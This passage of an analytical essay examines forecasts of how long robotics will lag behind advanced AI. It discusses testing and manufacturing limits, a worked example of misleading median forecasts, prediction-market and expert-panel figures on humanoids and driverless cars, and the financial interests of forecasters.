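Making desk work 100 times faster instead of 10 saves only about one year in each row, while making physical work four times faster saves six years. People could therefore agree entirely about how intelligent AI will become and still disagree by years about the lag, because they expect different values of $k$.

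Some physical work is easy to speed up by doing more of it at once. As with driverless cars, showing that a serious failure happens less than once in a million hours takes about 3 million hours without one. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would log those hours in 150 days, and 10,000 robots would do it in 15. But after 150 days each robot has run for only 3,000 hours, which can't show directly whether its elbow will last five years at that pace, or 36,500 hours. Engineers can wear parts out sooner by running them under harsher conditions, but they then have to assume that the parts fail the same way in normal use.

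Factories are another limit. Denain and Rivière point out that output can't grow much faster than its current trend until new plants open. Data is the third limit, and AI could affect it more. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) predicts that the speed of future advances will depend on good training data, on combining foundation models with simulation, and on understanding the physical world. If AI built much better simulators, they could replace many real trials.

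The evidence so far is better for a large $s$ than for a large $k$. In Anthropic's robot dog experiment, Claude did the programming far faster than people had, but it couldn't push the ball back. But Generalist AI's robots now need only about an hour of robot data for a new task, which suggests that $k$ can rise too. A lag of less than a year would require large gains in both, and factories that were already running.

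Part of the gap between Lee's forecast and the optimists' comes from using different endpoints. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. If companies started at 200,000 a year and doubled production annually, they would need about eight and a half years to make the first 100 million and twelve to make a billion. Much of Lee's lag could therefore be ordinary factory growth after a takeoff had begun.

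### A median that neither side expects

Suppose that one group of experts expects automated research soon and a short lag, and puts the takeoff around 2031, while another expects delays in both and puts it around 2048. A forecaster who can't decide between them gives 45% to the first view and 55% to the second. If the first view is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years and the second has one of five, her chance of a takeoff by year $t$ is

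$$P(R \le t) = 0.45\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-2031}{2}\right) + 0.55\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-2048}{5}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The total reaches 50% in 2041. But the first group thinks the takeoff will almost certainly have started long before then, and the second gives only a 9% chance that it will have started at all. The five years centred on 2041 contain about 9% of her probability, compared with 36% for the five years centred on 2031 and 21% for those centred on 2048. If she published only her median, readers would prepare for a date that she herself considers unlikely.

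The median is also unstable. The table shows how it moves as she changes only the weight on the early view.

| Weight on the early view | Median date |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2043 |
| 45% | 2041 |
| 50% | 2036 |
| 55% | 2034 |
| 60% | 2033 |

A small change of mind, from 45% to 55%, moves the median date by more than seven years. Someone who saw only that date might think robotics had advanced astonishingly.

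Real experts are probably less neatly divided than the two groups in the example. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes 51% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. In the example, disagreement between the groups accounts for about 82%. With more uncertainty within each group, the dip between 2031 and 2048 would be shallower and the median less misleading. But the 51% is an average across many questions and doesn't show how divided experts are about robots, so a survey should publish the whole distribution of answers.

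### Current forecasts about robots

In March 2026, industry figures at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in China, predicted that humanoids would take two to ten years "to hit the market at scale", according to Caixin Global's *Bringing Humanoid Robots to Market Could Be Anywhere From Two Years to* (2026). The article's AI-generated digest gives the individual forecasts:

- Wang Xiaogang, chairman of ACE Robotics, expected a tipping point by 2027.
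- Chen Jianyu, founder of the robot maker Robot Era, said commercial viability was five to ten years away.
- Shao Hao, chief scientist of the phone maker Vivo's robotics lab, said a breakthrough was ten years away.

The speakers may disagree less than their range of dates suggests, because a tipping point, commercial viability and a breakthrough are different events. Wang's date depends on robot data growing from 100,000 hours to 10 million. The total would have to double about every three months to reach 10 million by the end of 2027, twice as fast as Generalist AI's dataset has grown. But his starting figure looks too low, since Generalist AI alone announced over 500,000 hours the following month.

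Public forecasting sites cover more precise events. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about whether a robot "capable of learning new tasks via video" will cost under $20,000 by then. In October 2025, 70 forecasters gave this a 42% chance. By July 2026, the chance had risen to 74%, with 112 forecasters. But many robots already cost less than $20,000, and the forecasters cite uncertainty about how the question will be judged as one reason to expect a yes. A robot could meet the description and still be too unreliable to be useful.

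In December 2025, the prediction market Manifold put the probability at 49% on the question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?*, which requires "a high level of reliability" at household chores. The Metaculus forecast was rising quickly around then, so the stricter wording can explain only part of the difference between the two forecasts.

Metaculus also hosts a series of robotics questions from Epoch AI. *Questions by exmateriae*, a list kept by the Metaculus user who posted them, showed these forecasts in mid-October 2026.

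| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will robots on sale be able to build IKEA furniture "on their own"? | November 2029 | 32 |
| When will they be able to build a personal computer? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will any organisation or state launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
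| How many robotics companies will reach a valuation of over $100 billion before 2032? | About 5 | 15 |

These dates are bold, because Rivière and Denain placed assembling IKEA furniture in their lowest category of readiness. The forecasters therefore expect robots to go from doing fragments of the task to being a commercial product that can do it in about three years. In June 2026, the forecast for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, six months later than it had been in October. However, the question has so few forecasters that a handful of new participants could have caused the change.

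The Metaculus date for robots building a house is about 18 years before the LEAP panel's conditional median for AGI. Either the Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner than the panel does, or they think robots can learn to build houses without it.

LEAP has asked in detail about one kind of robot, the self-driving vehicle. Its question, given in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, is what percentage of US ride-hailing trips will be in vehicles "classified SAE Level 4 or above", which drive themselves within set limits without a person ready to take over. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median expert predicted 7.3% in 2027 and 20% in 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, predicted 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

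Mayland and the experts nearly agree about 2030 but differ by a factor of three about 2027. Mayland assumed the share would roughly double every year, while the experts' figures imply it will triple each year until 2027 and then grow by only about 40% a year. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly as capabilities improve but discharges slowly into the physical world, because companies must expand city by city and deal with one regulation after another.

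### Who gains from an early date

All three Boao speakers work for companies developing robots. Elon Musk has an even more direct interest, since his pay deal with Tesla reportedly doesn't pay out in full until the company has sold a million humanoids (Cone and McLoughlin, 2025, *Are humanoid robots creepy?*). In 2022 he said people could probably buy one "within three to five years", meaning by 2027. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected US consumers to be able to buy one in May 2029, with a range from July 2027 to June 2033.

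Banks also gain from enthusiasm, because they earn fees when companies raise money. Cone and McLoughlin cite Goldman Sachs' projection of $38 billion in humanoid sales by 2035 and Morgan Stanley's projection of a $5 trillion market by mid-century. Neither projection is a forecast of when a takeoff will happen, and the second extends far beyond the period for which anyone has a good forecasting record.

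Skeptics can have a financial interest too. Cosima du Pasquier, who told O'Brien that humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb", runs a company that gives robots a sense of touch, one of the abilities humanoids lack.

The leaders of the main AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, far sooner than most LEAP experts do. Their commercial interest is a reason to check these forecasts, but it doesn't show which way they are wrong. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of the LEAP panel's industry professionals and those of its economists, computer scientists and policy experts, so the optimism may be specific to people who run AI companies, or to what they say in public.

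### What would change forecasters' minds

Some of these disagreements are about definitions, so better robots would not settle them. A $15,000 robot that learned from videos but broke a plate a day would count towards the Metaculus question and against the Manifold one. Brooks's claim that technologies take over 50 years to reshape the economy is about the end of a process, whereas Wang's date is for its beginning. Forecasters can find out how much of a disagreement is about definitions by giving dates for the same event, such as a million robots doing paid manual work at a stated success rate. Any remaining difference must come from their views about AI or the lag.

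Forecasters should disagree less about AI timelines as results come in on longer tasks. LEAP's experts gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. If AI reaches that level in 2027, those experts should move $A$ earlier. If it still hasn't in 2033, Cotra and the AI Futures Project should move their $A$ later. Neither result would show how long robots will take afterwards.

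In the Asterisk debate, Cotra and Lee named several observations that bear on the lag. Cotra wants to see how quickly robotic hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are making. If general-purpose robots stopped getting better at coping with changes in their surroundings, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She guesses that keeping the AI industry's mines, power plants and chip factories running takes tens of millions of people today, and she would track how fast that number falls.

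Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. A rapid rise in numbers would persuade him even if the robots were mediocre, because cheap, reliable machines with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment with bigger knobs. But if robotics advanced quickly and companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines were doing 95 to 99% of each job and people were doing the rest. Cotra puts less weight on the robots' shape and would count any automation of the supply chain as progress.

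The driverless share of ride-hailing trips in 2027 will be an early test of how fast physical technology spreads. A result near 7% would count against Mayland's slow battery, and a result near 2% would support it. But driving involves no grasping, so this test can't settle the argument about hands.

The most direct test of $k$ would compare progress in software with progress in robotics as AI takes over more of its own development. Suppose software began improving three times as fast. If robots' failure rates in unfamiliar homes kept falling at the old pace, Lee's side would have the better estimate of the lag. If those rates also fell three times as fast, forecasters should estimate a shorter lag.
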